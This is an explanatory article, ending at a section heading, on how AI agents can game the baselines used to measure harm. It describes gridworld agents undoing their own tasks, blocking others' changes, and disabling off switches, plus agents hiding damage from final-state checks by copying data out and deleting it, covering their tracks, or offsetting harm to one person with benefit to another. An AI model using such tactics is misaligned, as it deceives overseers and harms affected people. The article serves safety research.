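# How AI agents can game the baselines used to define harm

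## How harm is measured against a baseline

Baseline gaming means lowering measured harm without lowering the harm that people care about. An AI agent can do this because many formal measures of harm compare what happened after the agent acted with a *baseline*, a state or course of events that represents how things would otherwise have been. The bigger the difference, the greater the measured harm. An agent trained to keep the difference small may do so by causing less damage, as its designers intend. It may also manipulate the comparison, for instance by cancelling effects that people wanted to keep, or by creating a situation in which doing nothing would be a disaster, so that whatever it does next looks mild.

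Two lines of research produced these measures. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, wanted to stop agents from causing *side effects*, meaning damage that the task does not require. A designer can reward a robot for carrying a box across a room but cannot list every vase it should avoid on the way. A general penalty for changing things would make that list unnecessary. Researchers in causal inference, many of them concerned with medicine, wanted to define what it means for a decision to harm a person. Researchers still use baselines. For example, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent as its baseline, and calls any performance below it detrimental.

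### The penalised reward

The side-effects work describes the world as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in a *state* s, which describes it completely. The agent picks an *action* a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less. One available action is the *no-op*, which means doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that the no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

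They then replace the plain reward with a penalised one:

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

In the penalty term, s is the state the action led to and s′ is the baseline state for the same moment. The *deviation measure* d turns the difference between them into a number, and β sets how heavily that number weighs against the task reward. The designers chose a penalty over a flat ban because some tasks need irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few steps a robot saves by walking through a vase, but not the large reward for making the omelette.

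*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this work, adds a world model as a third ingredient, alongside the baseline and the deviation measure. The model must be good enough to predict what each course of action leads to. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model for working out the baseline.

### Three baselines

Suppose a robot starts work in a room with two cups and a lit candle ten centimetres tall, which burns down by one centimetre per time step. In the first step the robot breaks one cup, in the second it crosses the room, and in the third it breaks the other cup. The candle now stands at seven centimetres and both cups are in pieces. The three standard baselines give three different pictures of how things should have looked:

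| Baseline | What it represents | Candle | Cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent was switched on | 10 cm | Both whole |
| Initial inaction | The world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since the start | 7 cm | Both whole |
| Stepwise | The world as it would be had the agent done nothing in place of its latest action only | 7 cm | First broken, second whole |

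Under the starting-state baseline, the robot receives a penalty for the cups and also for the candle, which it never touched. Under the initial inaction baseline, it receives no penalty for the candle, but it gets one for both cups at every step while they stay broken. Under the stepwise baseline, it receives a single penalty for each cup, when it breaks that cup.

The starting-state and initial inaction baselines are *fixed*, so the robot's later actions can't change them. The stepwise baseline changes as the robot acts, because each new comparison starts from the state its earlier actions produced. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to remove the motive for *offsetting*, in which an agent reverses its own effects to return to a fixed baseline. The paper also describes the assumption behind each baseline. A designer who uses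 the starting state assumes that the world was already arranged well when the agent arrived. One who uses initial inaction assumes that processes under way at the start will arrange the world well if left alone, and one who uses the stepwise baseline assumes that such processes, including people, keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does.

### Three deviation measures

Two of the common deviation measures rest on *reachability*. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

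R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. R equals 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. When γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

- *Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state: d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′).
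- *Relative reachability* is the average loss of access to all possible states x, compared with the access the baseline state would give: d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), where |S| is the number of states.
- *Attainable utility* swaps states for a set of n auxiliary reward functions, and averages the change in the best total V that the agent could earn on each of them: d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|.

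The cups show how unreachability and relative reachability differ. This example leaves out the candle and sets γ to 1. Two cups, each whole or broken, make four possible states. From two whole cups the robot can reach all four, since it can always break something. From one broken cup it can reach two, and from two broken cups only the state it is in. Against a baseline of two whole cups, relative reachability is therefore 2/4 for one broken cup and 3/4 for two. Unreachability is 1 in both cases because the robot cannot get back to two whole cups, so breaking the second cup adds no further penalty.

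Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this flaw in a *gridworld*, a simulated floor of squares, where a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could push the box into a corner or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere else. Both pushes were irreversible, but only the first left the box stuck. With the unreachability penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner whatever the baseline, while with relative reachability or attainable utility it took the longer route.

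Attainable utility also penalises gains as well as losses, unlike the usual form of relative reachability. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that avoids shutdown can get more reward than it otherwise would, and a measure of losses alone would miss that. They used random auxiliary reward functions, and as few as five produced cautious behaviour in their gridworlds.

### Why the starting state was not enough

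The robot cannot make the candle taller, so fewer states stay within reach as the candle burns down. If the penalty is relative reachability against the starting state, the robot can lower its penalty by blowing the candle out. This is *interference*, which means stopping changes that other people or processes are causing so that the world stays near the baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to test for it. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry diner at the end of the belt eats whatever arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square unrelated to the sushi. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt by stepping into the dish's square.

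An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time and scored 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired. With the starting-state baseline and either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty, the agent took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. The experimenters tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best, so a poorly tuned β does not explain the result. Switching to either inaction baseline raised the score to nearly 1, because the diner also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

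The one exception was the unreachability penalty, which did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline. The agent could never restore the starting arrangement, so the penalty stayed at its maximum whatever the agent did and did not influence its behavior. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, the lead researcher, Victoria Krakovna, called this an artifact of the gridworld and said she would have expected that penalty to cause interference too.

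Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour in a separate test in which a pallet slid towards a human. Of the seven agents they compared, only the one with a starting-state baseline acted specifically to stop the pallet.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later defined interference formally. The definition uses a *default policy*, which represents what the agent would otherwise have done. When the task reward is removed, the agent earns only the term meant to prevent side effects. If some other policy then earns more than the default policy, that term has created an incentive to interfere.

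The simplest example has two states, old and new. By default the world passes from old to new and cannot go back, but the agent can hold it in the old state. The side-effects term rewards the agent for staying able to complete whatever task might come next. The agent gains by blocking the change whenever F(old) > (1 − γ) · F(new), where F is the probability that the next task requires that state. With γ at 0.99, this holds whenever the next task is more than a hundredth as likely to require the old state as the new one. The incentive to block the change is therefore hard to avoid unless the designer builds in a comparison with the default.

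The 2020 paper also tested a version of Sushi in which the agent had to take a longer route to interfere. Without a default policy, the agent still removed the sushi in every episode. When the researchers counted only future tasks that would also have been achievable after following the default policy, the agent stopped interfering. A version that estimated the values with a neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the default policy and 0.05 times with it. These environments are tiny, but the same incentive appeared in three separate set-ups, and the two-state example shows that it comes from how the reward is calculated.

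### Counterfactual harm

The second line of research asks about harm to a person, and its most common answer is also a comparison. An action harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent not taken it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Let a be the action taken, x the circumstances, y the outcome, and U how good things are for the person. Let ā be the *default action*, the one that the comparison puts in place of a. Then the harm is

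h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have led to. For each one, the formula takes the probability that this person, given what actually happened to them, would have had outcome y* under the default. It multiplies that by how much better off they would have been, and counts zero if they would have been no better off. Averaging over the outcomes that a might produce gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it. Richens and colleagues then have the agent maximise U − λh, which has the same shape as the penalised reward above, with λ in the place of β.

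The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The harm calculation uses three independent patient traits: half of all patients are robust and would survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are fatally allergic to treatment 2.

A patient on treatment 1 dies only if they are both resistant and not robust, so the recovery rate is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 kills only allergic patients, and its recovery rate is also 0.8. But everyone who dies on treatment 1 would have died untreated, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 were robust and would have lived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This fits the intuition that a doctor should prefer treatment 1.

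The figure of 0.1 assumes that allergy and robustness are independent. If no robust patient were allergic, treatment 2 would have an expected harm of 0, and if every allergic patient were robust, it would be 0.2. An ordinary trial would give the same recovery rates in all three cases, because nobody can observe one patient both with and without the drug. Computing counterfactual harm therefore requires a causal model as well as data, and errors in the model can make the estimate wrong.

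### The default is an input

Both treatments were compared with no treatment. Nothing in the formula required that. Richens and colleagues are explicit that the default action is part of the question someone puts to the definition, and that they offer no general method for choosing it. Their model of the patients makes it easy to see how much depends on the choice. These are the expected harms of each action under each possible default:

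| Action taken | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 |

If treatment 2 is the default, the ranking of the two treatments reverses, even though the patients' outcomes are the same. The top row matches a pair of cases that Richens and colleagues discuss. A passer-by who leaves a patient untreated does no harm, since nobody expected them to act, but a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 does harm by leaving the patient untreated.

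They regard this flexibility as a strength, because everyday talk about harm also relies on unstated comparisons. That seems right for a person trying to ask a clear question, but it is less reassuring when the answer affects the score of an agent that would benefit from a different comparison. Other definitions also leave the baseline to be chosen. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to a series of decisions and scores each action relative to a named alternative, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a baseline decision as given. A rival definition by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern uses a default level of utility, which someone also has to pick.

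Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that the choice of baseline can matter even when every comparison looks reasonable. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics leave at least as many patients better off as worse off compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. Yet between two thirds and five sixths of patients would do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A clinic that started with no treatment and updated its default after each trial would still end up giving weak antibiotics. Their rule depends on how many patients do worse, not on how much worse they do, so the result does not carry over directly to the formula of Richens and colleagues, which weighs the size of each loss.

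Side-effects researchers have not settled the choice of default either. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say that the default policy represents what happens by default, which need not be safe, and they leave the choice of policy to future work. Gridworlds have a no-op action, but Krakovna told AXRP that "doing nothing" is not so well defined in the real world. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of agents' actions, treats the choice as a security problem. Under the proposal, a contract fixes the default in advance so that an operator cannot look at the price and then pick the default that makes the gap smallest.

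Fixing the default stops people from swapping it, but the agent can still influence both the actual events and the events used for comparison. It can push actual events back towards the baseline by reversing its own effects or blocking changes that others are making. It can also worsen the events used for comparison with a *commitment*, an earlier step that changes what its later inaction would lead to.

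Some proposals for guaranteed safe AI would use a *verifier*, a procedure that takes a model of the world and a formal property and checks whether an agent's behaviour satisfies the property. Here, the verifier would have to prove that the measured gap between the outcome and the baseline stays below some limit in every course of events the agent's policy could produce. It would also have to prove that the agent did not keep the gap below that limit by manipulating either side of the comparison.

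## Undoing one's own effects under a fixed baseline

An agent is offsetting when it reverses its own effects. People often want this, as when a robot tidies up after itself. But under a fixed baseline, the intended result of a task also counts as a deviation, so once the agent has collected its reward, it has a reason to undo what it was asked to do.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Vase to test for this. A conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then leave it alone.

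In the initial inaction baseline, the vase breaks because nobody takes it off the belt. A rescued vase therefore counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized at every step while the vase stays whole. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

Suppose 16 steps remain after the rescue, and the agent is penalised 3 points for each step the vase is safe, until the vase is back on the belt. Returning the vase after two penalised steps reduces the agent's total penalty from 48 points to 6.

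| Course of action | Reward | Total penalty | Net | Vase at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Broken |
| Rescue the vase and keep it safe | 50 | 48 | 2 | Whole |
| Rescue the vase and put it back | 50 | 6 | 44 | Broken |

Choosing a different β doesn't solve the problem. If the designers halve the penalty, the agent's net return is 26 for keeping the vase safe and 47 for putting it back. If they double it, the returns are −46 and 38, so a lasting rescue is worse than doing nothing, while a temporary one is still better. Putting the vase back always avoids 14 steps of penalty. The agent will do it unless the act itself lowers the return by more than that, and in this gridworld it doesn't lower the return at all.

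The timing of the reward also matters, because the agent receives its 50 points when it rescues the vase and keeps them whatever happens to the vase afterwards. One proposed fix is to reward the agent for every step on which the vase is whole.

### Two experiments

Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each state. Over the first 9,000 of 10,000 training episodes, the agent chose a steadily shrinking share of its actions at random, and over the last 1,000 it always took the action it rated best. They ran every combination of baseline and deviation measure with 20 random seeds, choosing β as they had for the Sushi test. They judged performance by a score hidden from the agent, which was 1 for leaving the vase safe and 0 for putting it back.

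An agent with no penalty almost never broke the vase and scored 0.98. An agent penalized using the initial inaction baseline and the discounted form of either unreachability or relative reachability scored 0. It took the vase off the belt, collected the points and then put the vase back, so a penalty meant to prevent breakages caused the vase to break.

Every deviation measure did well with the starting-state baseline, because the vase was whole at the start, and with the stepwise baseline, which doesn't reduce the penalty when the agent undoes a change.

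Turner and colleagues reimplemented the same puzzle and called it Offset. The agent earned a reward of 1 for rescuing the vase. If it then put the vase back, the experimenters subtracted 2 from its performance score, a penalty the agent could not see. A lasting rescue scored 1 and a temporary one −1. Most of their agents, including the two that failed, planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld, so poor learning cannot explain the failures.

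Five of the seven agents passed. The two that failed both used initial inaction as their baseline. One was a relative reachability agent, and the other was a version of the attainable utility agent in which the experimenters had changed only the baseline, from stepwise to initial inaction. This version passed the other four tests in the paper, and the original passed all five, which points to the baseline as the cause. The agent with no penalty again left the rescued vase where it was.

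The two papers agree, but both used the same small puzzle, in which the agent gives up nothing by returning the vase. Their results show that the penalised reward creates this incentive, but not how often a larger system would act on it.

### Why some deviation measures escaped

In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, some measures did not lead to offsetting, even with the initial inaction baseline. A simplified version of the puzzle shows why. Suppose there are only two states, whole and broken. In the baseline world, the vase has already broken and cannot become whole again. In the actual world, the vase is whole, and the agent could still reach the broken state in, say, four steps by returning it to the belt.

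With γ at 0.99, the reachability of the broken state from the whole one is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. With γ at 1, it is 1. The penalties per step, before multiplying by β, are then as follows:

| Deviation measure | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 0.04 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, losses only | 0.02 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, losses and gains | 0.52 | 0.5 |

In the full experiment, the agent put the vase back under all four designs with a positive entry here and left it safe under the two with a zero. Even 0.02 was enough to make the agent put it back, because it had nothing else to gain or lose once it had its 50 points.

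The table also shows that the penalty has two separate sources. Discounting adds a small penalty because a rescued vase takes a few steps longer to break, and counting gains adds a large one because an intact vase gives the agent options that the baseline world has lost. An undiscounted measure that counts only losses does not penalize the rescue, so the agent has no penalty to offset.

Attainable utility behaved similarly where the researchers could test it. The discounted version that counted both gains and losses led to offsetting. The discounted version that counted only losses sometimes avoided offsetting, which the researchers attributed to training that had probably not converged. They left out the undiscounted version because of convergence problems.

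An undiscounted, losses-only measure has two drawbacks. It ignores every change the agent could still reverse, so a robot could move all the furniture in a building without penalty as long as it could move it back. The measure also did badly in another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, in which an agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches its goal. With the initial inaction baseline, agents whose penalty counted only losses disabled the switch, including the undiscounted relative reachability agent that had left the vase safe.

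The escape also depends on the rescue staying reversible. Suppose the belt is about to shut down for good, and the agent has no other way to break the vase. After the shutdown, the agent can no longer reach the broken state, and the measure counts that as a loss at every later step. So the agent has a reason to put the vase back while the belt is still running.

### When benefits count as zero

Counterfactual harm avoids the problem differently, by counting only losses relative to the default action. Suppose the owner values a whole vase at 1 and a broken one at 0, and the default action is to do nothing. The rescue leaves the owner better off than the default would have, so its harm is 0 and the agent has no penalty to avoid by undoing it.

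The measure does not give the agent a reason to keep the vase safe either. If the agent rescues the vase and then puts it back, the owner ends up with a broken vase, as they would have under the default, so the two actions taken together also have a harm of 0. The formula that Richens and colleagues propose subtracts harm from the person's utility, and the utility term favours the lasting rescue. But if a designer attaches the harm penalty to some other reward, such as a one-time payment for taking vases off belts, the agent is indifferent to whether the vase stays safe and would put it back for any small advantage.

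A rival definition can count the second breakage as harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, replace the default action with a default level of utility d, and they compare what the agent did with everything else it could have done. If the action caused outcome o where an alternative would have led to o′, the harm is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

where u is the person's utility, and the definition takes the largest such value over all the alternatives. If d is the utility of having a whole vase, then putting the vase back has a harm of 1, because the agent could have left it safe. By the same calculation, an agent that never touches the vase also does a harm of 1. If d is the utility of a broken vase, both harms are 0.

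### Harming one person and helping another

Ignoring benefits removes the motive to undo a rescue, but a designer can let benefits back in by adding people's utilities together too early. Richens and colleagues define benefit as the mirror image of harm and prove that the two account for the whole difference in expected utility between an action a and the default ā:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[benefit | a] − E[harm | a]

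The treatment example gives a quick check. Of all patients, Treatment 2 saves 40% who would have died untreated and kills 10% who would have lived. The difference is 30 percentage points, which matches the rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 80%.

An agent that only maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. An agent with the harm penalty needs 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm. Because the formula sets gains to zero before it averages, a good chance of a cure does not cancel a small chance of death.

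Richens and colleagues define harm for a single person, the user. With several people, a designer might let U stand for everyone's total utility. Suppose the agent lowers Ann's utility by 10 units and helps nobody. The total falls by 10, so the measured harm is 10. If the agent then raises Ben's utility by 10, the total returns to its baseline and the measured harm is 0, although Ann is still 10 units worse off. Raising λ has no effect because it now multiplies zero.

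If the designer instead calculates the harm to each person before adding up the results, Ann's loss counts as 10 and Ben's gain as 0. The agent can still help Ben, but doing so no longer reduces the measured harm.

Beckers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a well-known case from moral philosophy. Five hospital patients will die without transplants, and a healthy passer-by called Billy has all the organs they need. Adding up utilities favours killing Billy, since five lives outweigh one. If the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him, while leaving him alone harms no one.

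Beckers and colleagues do not think that adding up individual harms is enough. Suppose two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most people would object more if the 1,000 all came from one poor minority than if they were picked at random. The paper therefore adds a fixed penalty whenever the average harm within a listed group exceeds the average for everyone by some margin. Someone has to list the groups in advance, so an agent optimising against this version could look for victims who don't form a listed group.

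An agent can also still offset a harm to one person with a benefit to the same person. If it damages Ann's health and pays her enough money, her overall utility may end up above the default, in which case the measured harm is zero. People accept many bargains of this kind, but they usually expect to be asked first, and the formula doesn't include Ann's consent.

### Telling repair from sabotage

Ruling out offsetting altogether would be a mistake. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. Closing the door undoes one of the agent's own effects, and everyone would want the agent to do it. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the door would have stayed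 shut if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline removes that reason, along with the reason to break the vase on the belt after rescuing it.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the effect's role in the task. The open door was only a means of getting to the shop, so undoing it is desirable. The unbroken vase was a consequence of completing the task, and probably the reason someone set the task, so the agent should leave it intact. They trace the problem to how designers write rewards. A designer usually rewards the event that marks completion, such as the vase leaving the belt. Listing and rewarding everything that should follow from that event is impossible for all but simple tasks, so most of these consequences earn no reward but are still penalized.

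This distinction helps a person reviewing what an agent did, but it is harder to build into a penalty because neither the baseline nor the deviation measure contains any information about the task's purpose. The same physical change can be a means in one task and the goal in another. Opening a door may only be a way to reach the next room, for example, but a locksmith's customer wants the door to stay open. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still unsolved and that the field needed a baseline that discourages harmful undoing but allows repair.

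Naiff and Goel point out that the initial inaction baseline gives an agent an incentive to reverse its earlier effects as far as possible, regardless of the harm this may do. They see little danger and often some value in reversing a short-term change, but reversing an old one can do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

Suppose an agent lays a temporary footbridge across a stream to carry building materials. Removing it the same week is sensible cleanup. After two years, a family may have chosen a school on the far bank because the bridge was there. Removing the bridge brings the stream closer to the baseline in both cases, but after two years it also leaves the family worse off. Lindner and colleagues' test would still class the removal as desirable, because the bridge was only a means to an end.

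### Reversals that erase other people's work

Software allows a direct test of Naiff and Goel's point because an agent can often restore a file or database exactly. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tried several recovery procedures on four small text files. In one scenario, an agent edited a file, someone else edited a different paragraph, and the procedure then tried to remove the agent's edit.

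Restoring a copy saved before the agent's edit erased the other person's work along with that edit in all four cases. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit in all four. When the two edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

The same problem occurred with a database. An agent created a table, and someone else later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. In Git, which records successive versions of a project, the standard undo command failed differently. A contributor had saved a new version after the agent's, and the command removed the contributor's version from the project history and left the agent's in place.

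Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses and ran them on local test files, so the results are weak evidence of how often such losses happen in practice. They do show that a real loss can occur even when the final state perfectly matches the starting state. A penalty with a starting-state baseline would have given the restored file and the restored database the best possible score.

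### Checks that look only at the end

Many tests of software agents finish by comparing the state of a database or a set of files with the state that a correct run would have produced. The expected state works like a fixed baseline, except that the comparison happens only once. The agent that put the vase back was still penalized for two steps of deviation. Under a check on the final state, it would not be penalized for those steps either, because the comparison misses anything the agent does and then reverses.

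This matters when an action has effects outside the system being inspected. Suppose an agent has to update one customer's address. It copies the whole customer table to an outside server, updates the address, and deletes the copy. The database now looks as it should, but anyone with access to the server may have kept the data. Likewise, if an agent deletes a message from the sent folder after someone has read it, that person still remembers what it said.

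Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents use, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), to estimate how many have effects like these. An action counts as fully restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because a backup cannot undo a disclosure.

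They rated 333 of the tools R0 and 115 R4, so by their ratings, 57% of the 203 tools that change anything have irreversible effects. These ratings are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system. He agreed with 75, judged 67 tools less reversible than the draft did, and judged six more reversible. The true share is therefore uncertain, but the review suggests that the drafts, if anything, overstate how reversible the tools' effects are.

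For such actions, the check has to come before the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi's system asks a person to approve any call rated R2 or above. They replayed recordings of 1,209 harmless runs through a version that also watches for data leaving the system, and it asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run.

Recording what happened along the way also catches effects that the final state hides. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks such as renewing a subscription. In the main experiment, the outside service carried out the agent's request but the confirmation got lost. An agent that assumes the request failed and sends it again may charge the customer twice. A test that checks only the agent's final answer can pass this agent and fail one that sensibly stopped.

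Sah and colleagues therefore used two checks. One inspected the final state of the environment, and the other counted duplicates and omissions in the history of effects on outside services. They ran each task twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without, producing 2,880 pairs of runs. The agents completed 83.54% of the tasks without the fault, but only 46.72% of those same tasks with it.

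When the system simply resent a request after an error, it produced duplicate effects in 53.33% of trials. Attaching a unique key to each request, so that the service could recognise a repeat, reduced the rate only to 45.42%. Three of the twelve services supported such keys, and those three produced no duplicates.

The main experiment used two small open models, with eight and three billion parameters, so its success rates are a poor guide to what the best current agents can do, though Sah and colleagues found the same gap between ordinary tasks and recovery in commercial models. Their agents were also making mistakes, not trying to get past a check. Still, a history of effects shows damage that a single look at the outcome misses, and this result carries over to baseline gaming. Such a history would also show a message that an agent sent and then deleted, if the monitor covers the service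 used to send it.

### How agents handle their own mistakes

If agents could reliably undo their errors, there would be a good case for allowing some offsetting. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) measured how close current agents come to this. They collected 129 errors that AI agents had made in earlier tests, restored the situation just after each error, and had other agents continue from there. The study covered 12 models and 5,760 attempts.

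Depending on the attempt, the agent received no help, a notice that something had gone wrong, the location of the error, or a repair plan. To recover completely, it had to fix the error, finish the task and leave protected data intact. In tests with a simulated user, it also had to follow the service's rules and tell the user about the error.

The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases without help and 27% with a plan. Knowing that there was an error, or where it was, made little difference to most models. These rates include 15 errors that Dokme and colleagues had proved impossible to fix and 57 for which they knew of no fix. On the errors with a known fix in the two test suites that GPT-6.1-sol ran, the best model recovered completely in 54% of cases with a plan.

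In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 84 attempts passed the task's own tests, but 40 of them left the original error in place, including a duplicate payment in some cases. An agent can therefore pass an outcome check without reversing anything if the check does not cover what the agent damaged.

In a suite of tool-calling tasks, agents fixed the error at some point in 84 attempts with a plan, but later undid the fix in 13 of them. Dokme and colleagues ran a control in which their own software corrected the error before the agent continued. The agents still undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

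Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs state by state. In nine, they could identify the exact moment when repair became impossible, and each time it was the mistaken action itself. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run. An incentive to clean up afterwards could have helped with those 14, but not with the nine.

Lindner and colleagues describe offsetting as an agent covering up its tracks. An honest repair can end in exactly the same state as a cover-up, so comparing states may not distinguish them. The requirement to tell the user addresses this gap. In the customer-service tests, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan, and no other model did so in more than 6%. A model that said nothing was not necessarily hiding the error, since it may not have noticed it, but its silence left the user unable to judge whether the repair was adequate.

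People can disagree about what counts as an adequate repair. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, define recovery as finding a route from a harmful state to a safe one, and they score the whole route as well as its end point. They collected 1,130 judgements from people comparing pairs of recovery plans. People rated eight qualities, including "side harms", meaning new damage done by the repair. Overall, they preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even if they were somewhat less thorough. A fixed baseline, by contrast, rewards the agent for reversing as much as it can.

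Li and colleagues then trained a model on these judgements and used it to choose among an agent's recovery plans. On 50 test tasks, human judges rated the resulting repairs 120 Elo points above those of the same agent without the model, which corresponds to winning about two in three comparisons. The repairs rated 45 points above those of an agent that followed written criteria, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons.

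Learned preferences can therefore improve on a general instruction to repair the damage. But when two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of those pairs may have been close in quality, though Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences over whose interests should come first and which risks matter most.

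## Delayed effects under a stepwise baseline

The stepwise baseline removes the agent's reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt, because it penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it. If the penalty for the rescue is 3 points, the agent loses them at the rescue, and the next comparison starts from a world where the vase is already safe. Returning the vase avoids no penalty and may add one, because it is another change.

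Turner and colleagues also wanted an agent to receive no penalty for doing nothing. Under either fixed baseline, an agent that has stopped acting can still be penalized. The stepwise baseline prevents this because it compares each action with the no-op, so doing nothing is compared with itself.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for the same two reasons, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still presents attainable utility as a comparison between one action and one baseline action. But many actions do their damage later, so if the agent is penalized only once, the penalty must already account for that damage when the agent acts.

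### A vase dropped from a tower

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tower, the vase takes three steps to reach the ground, and the deviation measure depends only on whether the vase is whole. Just after the drop, the vase is whole both in the actual world and in the baseline, where the agent is still holding it. One step later, the new baseline starts with the vase already falling. The vase therefore breaks in both the actual world and the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty.

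The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The penalty compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline state. Once the agent lets go of the vase, the vase hits the ground in the first rollout but stays in the agent's hand in the second, so the penalty counts the damage immediately.

Krakovna and colleagues give a formula for this. Let V(s) be any value that the deviation measure uses, such as how easily the agent can reach some particular state from s. Let I(s) be the state that follows s after one no-op. The *rollout value* of s is a weighted average of V along the rollout:

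RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ · V(I(s)) + γ² · V(I(I(s))) + …]

The weights add up to 1, so RV is on the same scale as V. Everything after the first term is γ times the rollout value of the next state. In a deterministic environment, a program can therefore compute it recursively:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

The paper's version of this line also multiplies the last term by 1 − γ, which does not match the sum above. The penalty then uses RV(s′) − RV(s) in place of V(s′) − V(s).

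For the tower, let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken, with γ at 0.99. A broken vase has a rollout value of 0. The value is 0.01 one step before impact, 0.0199 two steps before and about 0.03 three steps before. A vase in the agent's hand has a value of 1. Letting go three steps before impact therefore incurs a penalty of about 0.97, while smashing the vase on the spot would incur a penalty of 1. The small discount is reasonable, since 0.97 is the present value of a penalty of 1 incurred three steps later.

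### Where the rollout stops

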